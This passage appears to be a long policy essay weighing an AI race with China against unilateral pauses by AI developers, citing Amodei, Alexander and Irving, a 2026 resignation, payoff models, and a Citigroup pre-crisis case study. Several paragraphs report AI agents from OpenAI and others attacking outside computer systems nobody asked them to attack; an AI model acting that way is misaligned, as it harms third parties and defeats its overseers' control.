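A country that falls behind in AI might lose the ability to defend itself, and people who fear this think it justifies risks that the prospect of a company losing money would not. They would keep building even if nobody could make the technology fully safe, because they expect a hostile state to build it anyway.

### The case for racing

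The argument depends on three claims: that advanced AI will determine which countries hold military and economic power, that China will not stop developing it, and that democracies that hold back will therefore give up power without making anyone safer.

The Trump administration adopted most of this as policy in July 2025. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, described the United States as racing for global dominance in AI and predicted that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030 and give a decisive military advantage to whoever built it first.

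Both American parties feared China before the current AI boom, and they still do. A speaker in a Carnegie Endowment discussion traced the fear to Trump's first term, when officials concluded that only China could displace the United States as the world's most influential country. The Biden administration kept that view.

When the heads of the big AI developers backed a slower pace on 12 September 2026, Trump answered on social media, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ChinaTechNews, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*, 2026). He also told reporters that winning would help with the risks (ChinaTechNews, *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*, 2026), but he dismissed many of the warnings as "things that won't happen". He is therefore an imperfect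 example of Prince's problem, because someone who doubts the danger has little to weigh against losing to China.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made a similar case that weekend. Berkowitz reported that Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". If slowing down would let China catch up, Sacks was daring the companies to harm their own country, so the dare makes more sense as a test of whether they meant their appeal.

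In the assurance game between two banks, a bank that held back alone got 0, and holding back was the better choice if the other bank was more likely than not to do the same. A state that holds back alone against a hostile rival might be coerced or conquered. If that outcome is worth −10 and the other payoffs stay the same, holding back is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 13*p* − 10, where *p* is again the chance that the rival holds back. Continuing is still worth *p* + 1. Both states would still prefer a joint halt, but holding back is better only when *p* is above 11/12, so a government would have to be about 92 percent sure that its rival would hold back too.

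### Amodei's narrower version

Amodei accepts much of this argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He thought Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and that if they kept control, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

But he concludes that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China's. The same limit applies to the pause in Alexander's Plan C.

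Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. But under the limit he sets, democracies can take that time only if they are that far ahead or China slows down too. The last step of his plan is therefore to seek coordination with authoritarian governments and some way to check that they comply. In his November essay, Amodei added that the United States should keep its export controls in the meantime.

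### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) run their own tests. UK AISI published its latest estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported how long it took to match an earlier American model.

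Some of these estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The best open-weight models of 2026 were Chinese and the best closed ones were American, so comparing the two types is a fair way to compare the two countries.

| Source and period | What it compared | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
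| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026, broadly unchanged since | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattack tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and an earlier American model | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. Companies release models every few months, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one. The pseudonymous writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, described three ways to calculate the lag. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The lag is eight months if counted from the January model, which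 the Chinese model has beaten, and two months if counted from the July model, which it has not matched. A straight line between the American scores reaches 105 in April, which gives a lag of five months. The writer preferred smooth lines of this kind.

The lag also depends on the task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that it had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Other analysts thought the gap might shrink to weeks, as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. But when government testers had the model attack a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to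 UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 tests of exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did much better. On three new simulated networks, it performed about as well as a model Anthropic had released in June. But EconoTimes reported that it was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a general index.

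Most of this evidence fits a lag of three to eight months. These comparisons mostly cover released models, so the true American lead is longer if developers are withholding stronger ones.

### Copying and chips

American developers accuse Chinese ones of catching up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Developers commonly do this with their own models, but the Americans say Chinese firms use false accounts to do it with competitors' models.

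In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, collected the allegations in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic said that four Chinese firms had used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It linked more than 28 million of the exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside the company has verified these counts.

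The dates suggest that copying does not fully explain why the American lead over China shrank. On Epoch AI's index, the lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The exchanges that Anthropic linked to Alibaba came later, between April and June 2026. Earlier copying may have gone undetected, but SCSP acknowledged real Chinese engineering gains and said the scores alone could not separate them from the effects of distillation.

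Copying might explain why Kimi K3 was weak at cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested. The public versions of American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so a copier would get fewer useful answers to train on. American companies borrow from China as well. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models.

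How long the United States could slow down without falling behind depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026) that people should ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed. They separated what China achieves with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets through American models, smuggled chips and espionage. If Chinese developers could improve only by copying, they would catch up with a stationary American leader but not pass it, whereas if they could do everything themselves, they would overtake it. Amodei's rule assumes something close to the second case, so it is too strict to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying.

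Chips are China's clearest weakness. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. Anthropic repeated the argument in a May 2026 policy paper. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, Anthropic cited an estimate that the Chinese chip maker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The company said China was close to the frontier because of distillation, smuggled chips and American computing power in foreign data centres. Anthropic would benefit commercially from tighter limits on Chinese rivals, so its account deserves some caution.

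But in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), an analyst at the research group Forethought, also found a large American advantage, of about nine to one in total computing power and about 3.5 to one between a leading American developer and its Chinese counterpart. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, because researchers cannot usefully run every experiment at once, so he estimated that the American developer would do research about 1.9 times as fast as the Chinese one.

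At that rate the American lead ought to be growing steadily. Since it isn't, following is probably much easier than leading, either because followers copy or because they already know which ideas work. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would also have less to follow.

### What China is trying to do

In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its later plans put more emphasis on using AI than on building superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science and public services. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach over 70 percent adoption by 2027. A month earlier the government had published a plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

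Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build superintelligence. On this reading, China mainly wants useful AI throughout its economy, and Americans are racing towards a goal that the Chinese government has not adopted.

Other evidence is more worrying. *Full Stack* (RAND, 2025) found that China was using industrial policy to support every layer of AI, from chips to applications. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in September 2025 of building superintelligence. These private ambitions could quickly become state policy if officials decided that the technology was decisive. The state also has reasons to play down any such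 aim, since announcing it would encourage Washington to tighten its controls on chips.

Statements from September 2026 do not settle whether China is racing. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) reported that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked Amodei's proposed restrictions as hostile and groundless. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* reported that China was promoting cooperation on AI and rejected the idea of a contest that others must stop it from winning. A government would say this whether or not it was racing. China's actions offer little more evidence, though the two countries took steps that month towards a hotline for AI incidents. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was similarly changing their mind about speed.

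Americans deciding whether to slow down need to know how China would respond, but they can only partly infer this from its current aims. If China mostly wants to apply AI, it might use the time to install existing models in more factories. But even if it is content to follow now, it might take the lead if it saw the United States stop.

### What a lead of a few months would confer

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. Bauschard argues that one country might have the best models while the other has more robots or factories, and that an American model released in September might be overtaken in October. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. His example is a Chinese system that could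 attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could neither detect nor repair.

Drones also need minerals, factories, trained crews and supply lines. A country couldn't build much of this from nothing during a few months' lead in models, but that lead might be long enough for a cyberattack, which needs no new factories.

Parrack puts more weight on computing power than on the lead in research, because computing power determines how many AI systems a country can run. Suppose China has one unit of it and the United States nine. If each used half a unit for research, China would have half a unit left to run AI, and the United States would have 8.5, or 17 times as much. Even with equally good models, the Americans could put far more AI to work in their economy and armed forces. Parrack therefore thinks the United States can slow its research without losing its advantage.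 He considers how this argument could fail. For example, China might pool its computing power when American companies could not, or export controls might stop working.

A short lead would be worth much more if AI began to speed up AI research. At today's pace, a six-month lead amounts to six months of progress. If research became five times as fast, the same lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old rate, and the follower might never catch up. Much of the argument for racing rests on this possibility. It is also Amodei's greatest safety worry, because he fears that AI that builds its own successors could advance faster than people can learn to understand and control it. The period when a lead is most valuable is therefore likely to be the most dangerous time to use it.

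### How talk of a race can help to start one

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm whether or not a race was under way, by making cooperation harder and tempting developers to neglect safety. In his 2025 paper, Ó hÉigeartaigh added that such talk might become self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that the winner will dominate the world, Chinese officials have a strong reason to enter the race even if they had not planned to. Each side can then cite the other's preparations as proof of a race, much as British politicians cited German shipyards in the naval scare of 1909.

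The story could also lead to war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

Supporters of racing can reply that the rivalry does not depend on what anyone calls it. China's 2017 plan came before the current alarm in Washington, and China would want advanced AI for its army and economy even if American politicians never mentioned a race. This is a good answer to the claim that rhetoric created the rivalry, but a weaker one to Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower point, because two countries can compete in technology in the ordinary way without either believing that the first to reach superintelligence takes everything.

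Amodei wants to negotiate with China while denying it chips. The chip controls might give Beijing a reason to bargain, or they might convince it that the United States wants a permanent advantage.

### Whether the winner would control what it built

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI might escape human control, but when discussing China he describes the same systems as weapons under a state's control. A government that won the race but could not control its AI would not gain the power it sought.

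The game between two states gave each side 1 if both continued and −10 to a state that held back alone. If racing is so dangerous that both sides lose control, the 1 becomes −10 as well. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, continuing is then worth 2*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 10, while holding back is still worth 13*p* − 10. Holding back is now better whenever *p* is above zero. The case for racing therefore requires that a race with both states in it be considerably safer than one that China runs alone.

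Amodei could answer that this is true because American companies are more careful, and there is some evidence that they are. The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and a maker cannot recall a model once anyone can download it.

These are failures to prevent misuse, however, and American developers have a poor record of controlling their own AI systems. Amodei wrote his essay partly in response to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. By late October, according to Parrack, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

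## The view that an actor can and should stop alone

Prince, Amodei and the American officials who want to beat China disagree about much else, but none of them thinks an actor in their position should stop while its rivals carry on. Their critics favour unilateral restraint, which means giving up or slowing a risky activity while rivals remain free to continue.

The critics argue on moral grounds that other people's willingness to do something gravely wrong doesn't make it acceptable to do it yourself. They also make a practical argument that an actor who stops may alert the public, deprive rivals of an excuse and set an example that some of them follow. Only the practical argument fails if nobody responds.

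### The complicity argument

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined an unemployed chemist, George, who hears of a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Williams thought that anyone who counted only consequences would have to tell George to take the job. He believed this reasoning ignored that George is responsible for his own work in a way that he isn't responsible for the other chemist's.

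Pace makes the same point about AI. He imagines a company that works on safety but decides to build a doomsday device, on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than a rival's and slightly smarter about safety. He asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Mowshowitz makes a weaker claim, that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

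Buterin's moral test in *Contra Scott on SURA* is to treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Refusing to build passes this test, because there would be no race if every developer refused, whereas they would all race if each built because it considered itself the careful one. But a rule of stopping, then resuming only if others carry on, also passes, since nobody would have cause to resume if everyone followed it. The test is therefore an argument against racing, but it doesn't show that a company must stay stopped whatever its rivals do.

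Besides making the comparison with Ukraine, Alexander told Buterin that he votes for the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and that he wouldn't ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. The voting comparison is weak, because a vote for the better party doesn't add to the harm the worse one might do. The nuclear comparison is closer, since a country's own arsenal is dangerous too. Pace replied by imagining a state that builds enough bombs to threaten human extinction so that it can seize power before another state does. He doubted that anyone would reward it for having the better motive.

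The disagreement is mainly about whether a careful developer adds to the danger or reduces it. If it reduces the danger, only someone who shares Williams's view of responsibility has a reason to object. If it adds to the danger, it also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, whereas a hockey player without a helmet mostly endangers himself.

### What "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" asks for

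Alexander rejects a position he named SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". In the definition that Mowshowitz quotes, companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Their employees, in both capabilities and alignment, must resign even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. Countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, carry on. Alexander says the position comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

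Buterin describes SURA more simply, as advice to employees who believe their company is recklessly building a technology that could end the world. He says they should quit at once, then explain the danger to the media and governments.

### A resignation in September 2026

Jacob Coxon did roughly this on 8 September 2026, when he announced on social media that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He said both companies were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly.

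He gave up money to say this, which makes him easier to believe. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. He had worked there for only four months and told Mills he had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that what sometimes seemed like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead.

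The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger paddo, reports that the first post had 169 million views by 13 September, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Leike had given a similar warning, and paddo attributes the difference to the public agreement of Coxon's former colleagues, who were still working at the companies.

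*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) described two of these replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another researcher there, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that more senior employees were more concerned.

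If paddo is right, Coxon's resignation had such an effect partly because other people had stayed, which weakens the argument that every worried employee should leave. But Hubinger and Marks might have said nothing if Coxon had stayed too. If all the senior people who share their concern left together, Anthropic might slow down considerably, or it might replace them with people who worry less.

Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but Anthropic kept building. Paddo points out that Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei's September essay said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. So the resignation was partly an appeal for a rule, and Coxon had more in common with Prince than the SURA label suggests.

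Developers publicly agreed on a slower pace four days after Coxon's posts, and Huamani and Chan presented the agreement as following his warning. His warning was probably not the only cause. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into outside computer systems over the summer. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that leaving can inform the public, but it only weakly supports the idea that leaving can make a company stop.

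### Slowing down as an option people rule out too early

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* that people worried about AI had mostly dismissed slowing it down before examining how to do it. They called it unrealistic, yet treated hugely ambitious technical plans as worth attempting. Someone who has never considered which companies might slow down, for how long, or what they would give up can't know that the plan is hopeless.

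Alexander himself makes a related complaint in his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes that the United States and China pause together, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone. The supporter is willing to discuss whether China would agree or cheat, but never gets the chance.

In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace argues against two reasons people give for hesitating. She thinks regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little. She also thinks a society that stopped would be unlikely never to start again, and compares this fear to that of a man on fire who refuses to let anyone put him out in case he can never get warm again.

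The comparison fits a society better than a company. People are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as useful as its developers expect, but a company that stops alone might lose the investors and engineers it would need to restart.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

Alexander's main objection is that SURA removes the wrong companies. The developers most likely to obey a moral appeal are those that already take alignment seriously, so the race would continue among the others. This is the selection argument, except that the careful firms leave out of conscience instead of being outcompeted. They would also lose influence over how anyone builds the most advanced models, and nobody would be left to carry out Plan C, his fallback.

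He thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is very unlikely to succeed under Plan C, that racing is wrong whatever its results, that racing uses up valuable time, and that resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replied that there could be other good reasons to stop. He agreed that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C, but tentatively expected reasonable forms to help it on balance. One more resignation or public call to stop would fall far short of removing every careful company.

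The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argued in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that a careful company that paused now would give up its lead before the lead mattered, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. He recalled that OpenAI declined to release GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, a decision that looks rather silly in hindsight. He also warned that companies will stop listening to critics who treat working for them as indecent. Mechanize, a company that was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, though Decker said his views were independent.

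### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional pause that works like this:

1. The company announces that it has stopped capability research. It may halt only its frontier training runs, or small experiments aimed at improving capabilities as well.
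2. It defines the halt for itself, using its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition that suits everyone.
3. It moves the affected staff to alignment research and products, and does not simply dismiss them.
4. It invites other companies and countries to join, and works with them to strengthen the definition and fit it to what they are doing.
5. It resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

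The prisoner's dilemma between two banks shows how much the last step matters. Each bank got 3 per period if both held back and 1 if both continued. If only one held back, it got 0 and its rival got 4. Suppose two AI companies face these payoffs for 11 periods. Company A stops in the first period, and Company B then decides whether to join it for the other ten.

| What A does | A's total if B joins | A's total if B never joins | Chance of B joining above which A gains by stopping |
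|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses, then resumes if B has not joined | 30 | 10 | 5 percent |
| Stops for good | 30 | 0 | About 37 percent |

If both companies carried on, A would get 11. A therefore needs far more confidence in B to stop permanently than to stop conditionally. A permanent stop also gives B less reason to join. Over the last ten periods, B gets 30 by joining. If it carries on instead, it gets 40 if A has left for good, but only 10 if A is going to resume.

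These figures assume that pausing does A no lasting harm. If A came back weaker and earned only half a point per period, the 5 percent would rise to 24 percent. The figures also assume that B would rather see both companies stop than both continue, which may not be true of a developer that doubts the danger.

The strawman charge is only partly fair. Alexander's definition of SURA excludes any plan for what to do if rivals carry on, so his objections don't answer Irving. But the complicity argument does lead to the position Alexander attacked. If building the technology is gravely wrong, a company can't resume merely because its rivals kept going, as Irving's fifth step allows it to do.

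### Whether a promise is easier to get than a stop

Alexander and Irving also disagree about what to ask of companies. Promising to stop if rivals stop seems less demanding than stopping regardless of what they do. Any company willing to stop regardless should also be willing to stop when its rivals do, and many other companies might make the promise too. On this reasoning, campaigners should ask for the promise.

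Irving denies that the promise is strictly easier to get. To keep it, a company must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which he says companies tend not to do. For example, a rival might halt its largest training run but continue small experiments, or say it has paused when it has only finished a model. A company that stops by its own definition doesn't have to resolve these ambiguities first.

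Both have a point, because a promise is easier to make than to carry out. In September 2026, for example, some AI developers backed a slower pace but kept building.

Irving's plan doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since the company must eventually judge whether others have joined, but the company makes that judgment after it has stopped. If the evidence is unclear, companies that have only exchanged promises go on building. A company that has already paused has to decide to start again, though its investors would press it to do so.

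Rivals also need evidence that an actor has stopped. In a 2023 exchange, David Manheim wrote that a unilateral halt was "not credible without assurances". Rob Bensinger, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, thought this was too strong. He considered even a voluntary, temporary moratorium worthwhile, though not enough by itself. Embedded evaluators could now provide some of the assurance Manheim wanted, if a company let them confirm that it had stopped training.

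### Which objections also defeat a conditional pause

A permanent exit would remove the most careful competitor from the race, which is a serious objection if that company really was making the race safer. The objection is much weaker against a conditional pause, because the company keeps its staff and can come back. The objection that the company would lose influence is also much weaker against a pause, because the company still has customers and models to study, and its safety researchers may have more help than before. It would lose some influence if it fell behind, though by Amodei's own account not all of it.

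Decker also objects that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has been solved, so a call for a pause is really a call for a permanent stop. A company whose rivals refuse to join doesn't face this problem, since it can resume without having solved anything. If they do join, the companies would need to agree on how much safety is enough. Grace's argument that society would eventually restart is some comfort to people who fear a permanent halt, but it doesn't settle when the companies should resume.

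Decker's point about timing counts against both versions, because a company can't get back the months it spends waiting. The milder form of Irving's halt, which pauses training but lets research continue, would do a company little harm, since Lifland estimates that a short delay in training sets progress back only days. But it would also put little pressure on rivals, who could wait for it to end. Halting research too would be a more convincing sacrifice, but a company with less than a month's lead would probably be behind by the time it learned whether anyone would follow.

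## Did competition keep Citigroup in the market?

Citigroup never tried a pause, so nobody can know whether its staff and clients would have left as Prince predicted. But later investigations showed how the bank made its decisions, and a few of its rivals held back. Fear of losing business explains Citigroup's loans for company takeovers fairly well, but much less about its mortgage securities, which Prince said he had thought were safe and which caused most of the damage.

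### A plan to take more risk

Citigroup had grown for years by buying other companies. Prince told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that this was no longer practical by the time he took over in October 2003. With revenues of up to $100 billion a year, growing by 10 percent through acquisitions meant buying a company with $10 billion of revenue, and few existed. He wanted to expand the businesses Citigroup already had. He soon had little choice, because in March 2005 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from large acquisitions until it improved its legal compliance. The ban lasted until April 2006.

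The law professor Arthur Wilmarth writes in *Citigroup*, his case study of the bank's failure, that analysts criticised Prince from 2005 to 2007 because Citigroup's costs were rising faster than its revenues and its share price lagged behind those of other big banks. In early 2005 Prince and Robert Rubin, who advised him on strategy, drew up a plan to earn more by taking greater risks in bond trading. Rubin wanted Citigroup to keep up with Goldman Sachs and other competitors. He later told the commission that he had recommended taking more risk only if the bank managed it properly.

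Citigroup was still competing to establish itself in mortgage securities, whereas Prince's remark about dancing described a bank that could not leave a market without losing the position it already held. In 2003 Citigroup ranked fourteenth among the banks that arranged collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the securities behind its largest losses. It arranged $7 billion of them in 2004, $18.5 billion in 2005 and $36.6 billion in 2006, and by 2007 it ranked first.

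### The buyout loans

Prince's explanation fits the buyout loans better. Between June 2005 and March 2007, Citigroup raised its limit on loans it had promised but not yet sold to investors from $35 billion to $100 billion. Its regulators later concluded that the bank wanted to keep 15 to 20 percent of the market and believed it had to take part in all six or seven of the biggest deals of 2007.

Investors began to lose interest in these loans in the spring of 2007. Citigroup and other banks responded with bridge loans, temporary finance that let a takeover go ahead before the permanent debt had buyers. A bridge loan earned the bank a fee and kept its client happy, but the bank had to keep the debt if no buyers came.

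Other banks were in the same position. Kenneth Lewis, who ran Bank of America, said in May 2007 that bankers would soon "look back and say we did some stupid things". In the same speech he boasted that his bank had taken part in seven of the fifteen largest buyouts of 2006.

Still, Citigroup was doing more than keeping old customers. It had risen from thirteenth in this business in 1999 to third by 2007, so the market share it was defending was fairly new. According to supervisors' notes, management also doubled the limits on its leveraged loan portfolio in early 2007, partly "in pursuit of earnings".

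By September 2007 the market had largely shut down, and Citigroup had promised $69 billion of buyout loans that it could not easily sell. It reduced this through sales and write-offs to $43 billion by the end of the year and $26 billion by the end of April 2008.

### How the mortgage securities worked

The mortgage securities were harder to understand. A bank would pool thousands of subprime mortgages and divide the right to the borrowers' payments into slices. The senior slices, usually 75 to 80 percent of the total, were paid first and got the highest credit rating. The lowest slice, 5 percent or less, took the first losses. Few investors wanted the slices in between.

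Banks therefore combined these middle slices from many pools into a new security, the CDO, and divided it in the same way. Rating agencies gave their top rating to about 80 percent of a typical CDO, even though the CDO consisted mostly of lower-rated pieces. They assumed that if mortgages in one region went bad, those elsewhere would probably be fine.

A hypothetical example shows what happened when this assumption failed. Suppose every pool has a senior slice of 78 percent, a middle slice of 18 percent and a bottom slice of 4 percent, and house prices fall everywhere, so that each pool loses 12 percent of its value. The bottom slice absorbs the first 4 points and the middle slice absorbs the other 8, which is 44 percent of its value. The senior slice loses nothing. But a CDO made entirely of middle slices also loses 44 percent. Its lower-rated fifth is wiped out, and the part that the agencies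 had rated safest loses about 30 percent.

The safest slices, called "super senior", paid too little interest to attract many buyers. From 2003 to 2006, Citigroup sold $25 billion of them to companies that it kept off its balance sheet. These companies raised the money to buy them by issuing commercial paper, short-term debt that they had to reissue every few days or weeks. To reassure investors, Citigroup's main banking subsidiary promised to buy the paper if nobody else would. Bankers called this promise a liquidity put.

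The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of its final report, explains why the puts were tempting. For each $1 billion CDO, Citigroup earned about $10 million for arranging the deal and another $1 million to $2 million a year for the put. The rules required it to set aside only about $1.6 million of capital, so the yearly fee alone could cover this in less than two years. The traders thought nobody would ever exercise the puts.

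In 2006 the bank's treasury department refused to allow any more puts. The CDO traders carried on arranging deals and kept the super-senior slices they could not sell. By September 2007 they held $18 billion of these. These slices, the $25 billion of puts, and nearly $12 billion of mortgages and securities waiting to go into new CDOs brought Citigroup's exposure to about $55 billion.

### Richard Bowen's warnings

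Some people inside Citigroup saw that its mortgages were poor quality. Richard Bowen supervised more than 220 underwriters, who checked home loans that Citigroup bought from other lenders. About $50 billion a year of these were prime loans, made to borrowers with good credit, and his staff checked only small samples of them after the purchase. He recounted in *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010) that the committee in charge was told that 95 percent of these prime loans met the bank's standards.

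In mid-2006 Bowen discovered that this figure combined the 40 percent of loans that had clearly passed with another 55 percent that would pass if missing documents, such as proof of the borrower's income, turned up and confirmed what the lender had said. The remaining 5 percent had failed. He therefore counted 60 percent of the loans as defective, and that share rose above 80 percent in 2007.

A borrower may still repay a loan that is missing a document. But Citigroup was selling most of these loans to investors such as Fannie Mae with a promise that they met its standards, so the investors could make it buy back the defective ones. Bowen also testified that a senior risk officer had changed his staff's rejections of many subprime loans to approvals.

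Bowen warned his managers repeatedly from June 2006. On 3 November 2007 he emailed Rubin and three other senior executives to ask for an investigation by Citigroup officers from outside his division. Within about three months the bank had reassigned all his underwriting responsibilities and placed him on leave.

Competition explains some of what Citigroup did. Managers praised staff for raising the bank from thirteenth place in American home lending in 2001 to third in late 2006. Bowen told the commission that Citigroup decided in 2005 to "hold our nose" and buy loans with little proof of income "if we want to stay in business". Competition might explain why the bank accepted weaker loans, since a stricter buyer would have got fewer loans. But no rival forced Citigroup to report loans with missing documents as satisfactory, or to take away Bowen's job after he pointed this out.

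Bowen's main warning concerned prime loans that Citigroup sold, not the CDOs that it kept. The bank later agreed to pay Fannie Mae and a similar company, Freddie Mac, more than $1.3 billion over loans it had sold them between 2000 and 2012. That was only about 1 percent of what Citigroup lost on all its loans and investments in the crisis.

### Losses and rescue

In mid-October 2007 Citigroup disclosed only $13 billion of its subprime exposure. It revealed the full $55 billion on 4 November, the day after Bowen's email, and Prince resigned. The bank expected to write down its subprime holdings by $8 billion to $11 billion, according to RealClearMarkets' *Commissioners Blast 2 Former Top Executives at Citigroup* (2010). It wrote down its buyout loans by $1.4 billion that autumn.

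The gap was still wide a year later, when Citigroup asked the government to protect it against losses on a large pool of assets. Wilmarth gives the original value of some of these assets and their written-down value.

| Assets Citigroup still held in November 2008 | Original value | Written-down value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDOs | $23.4 billion | $12.2 billion | 48 percent |
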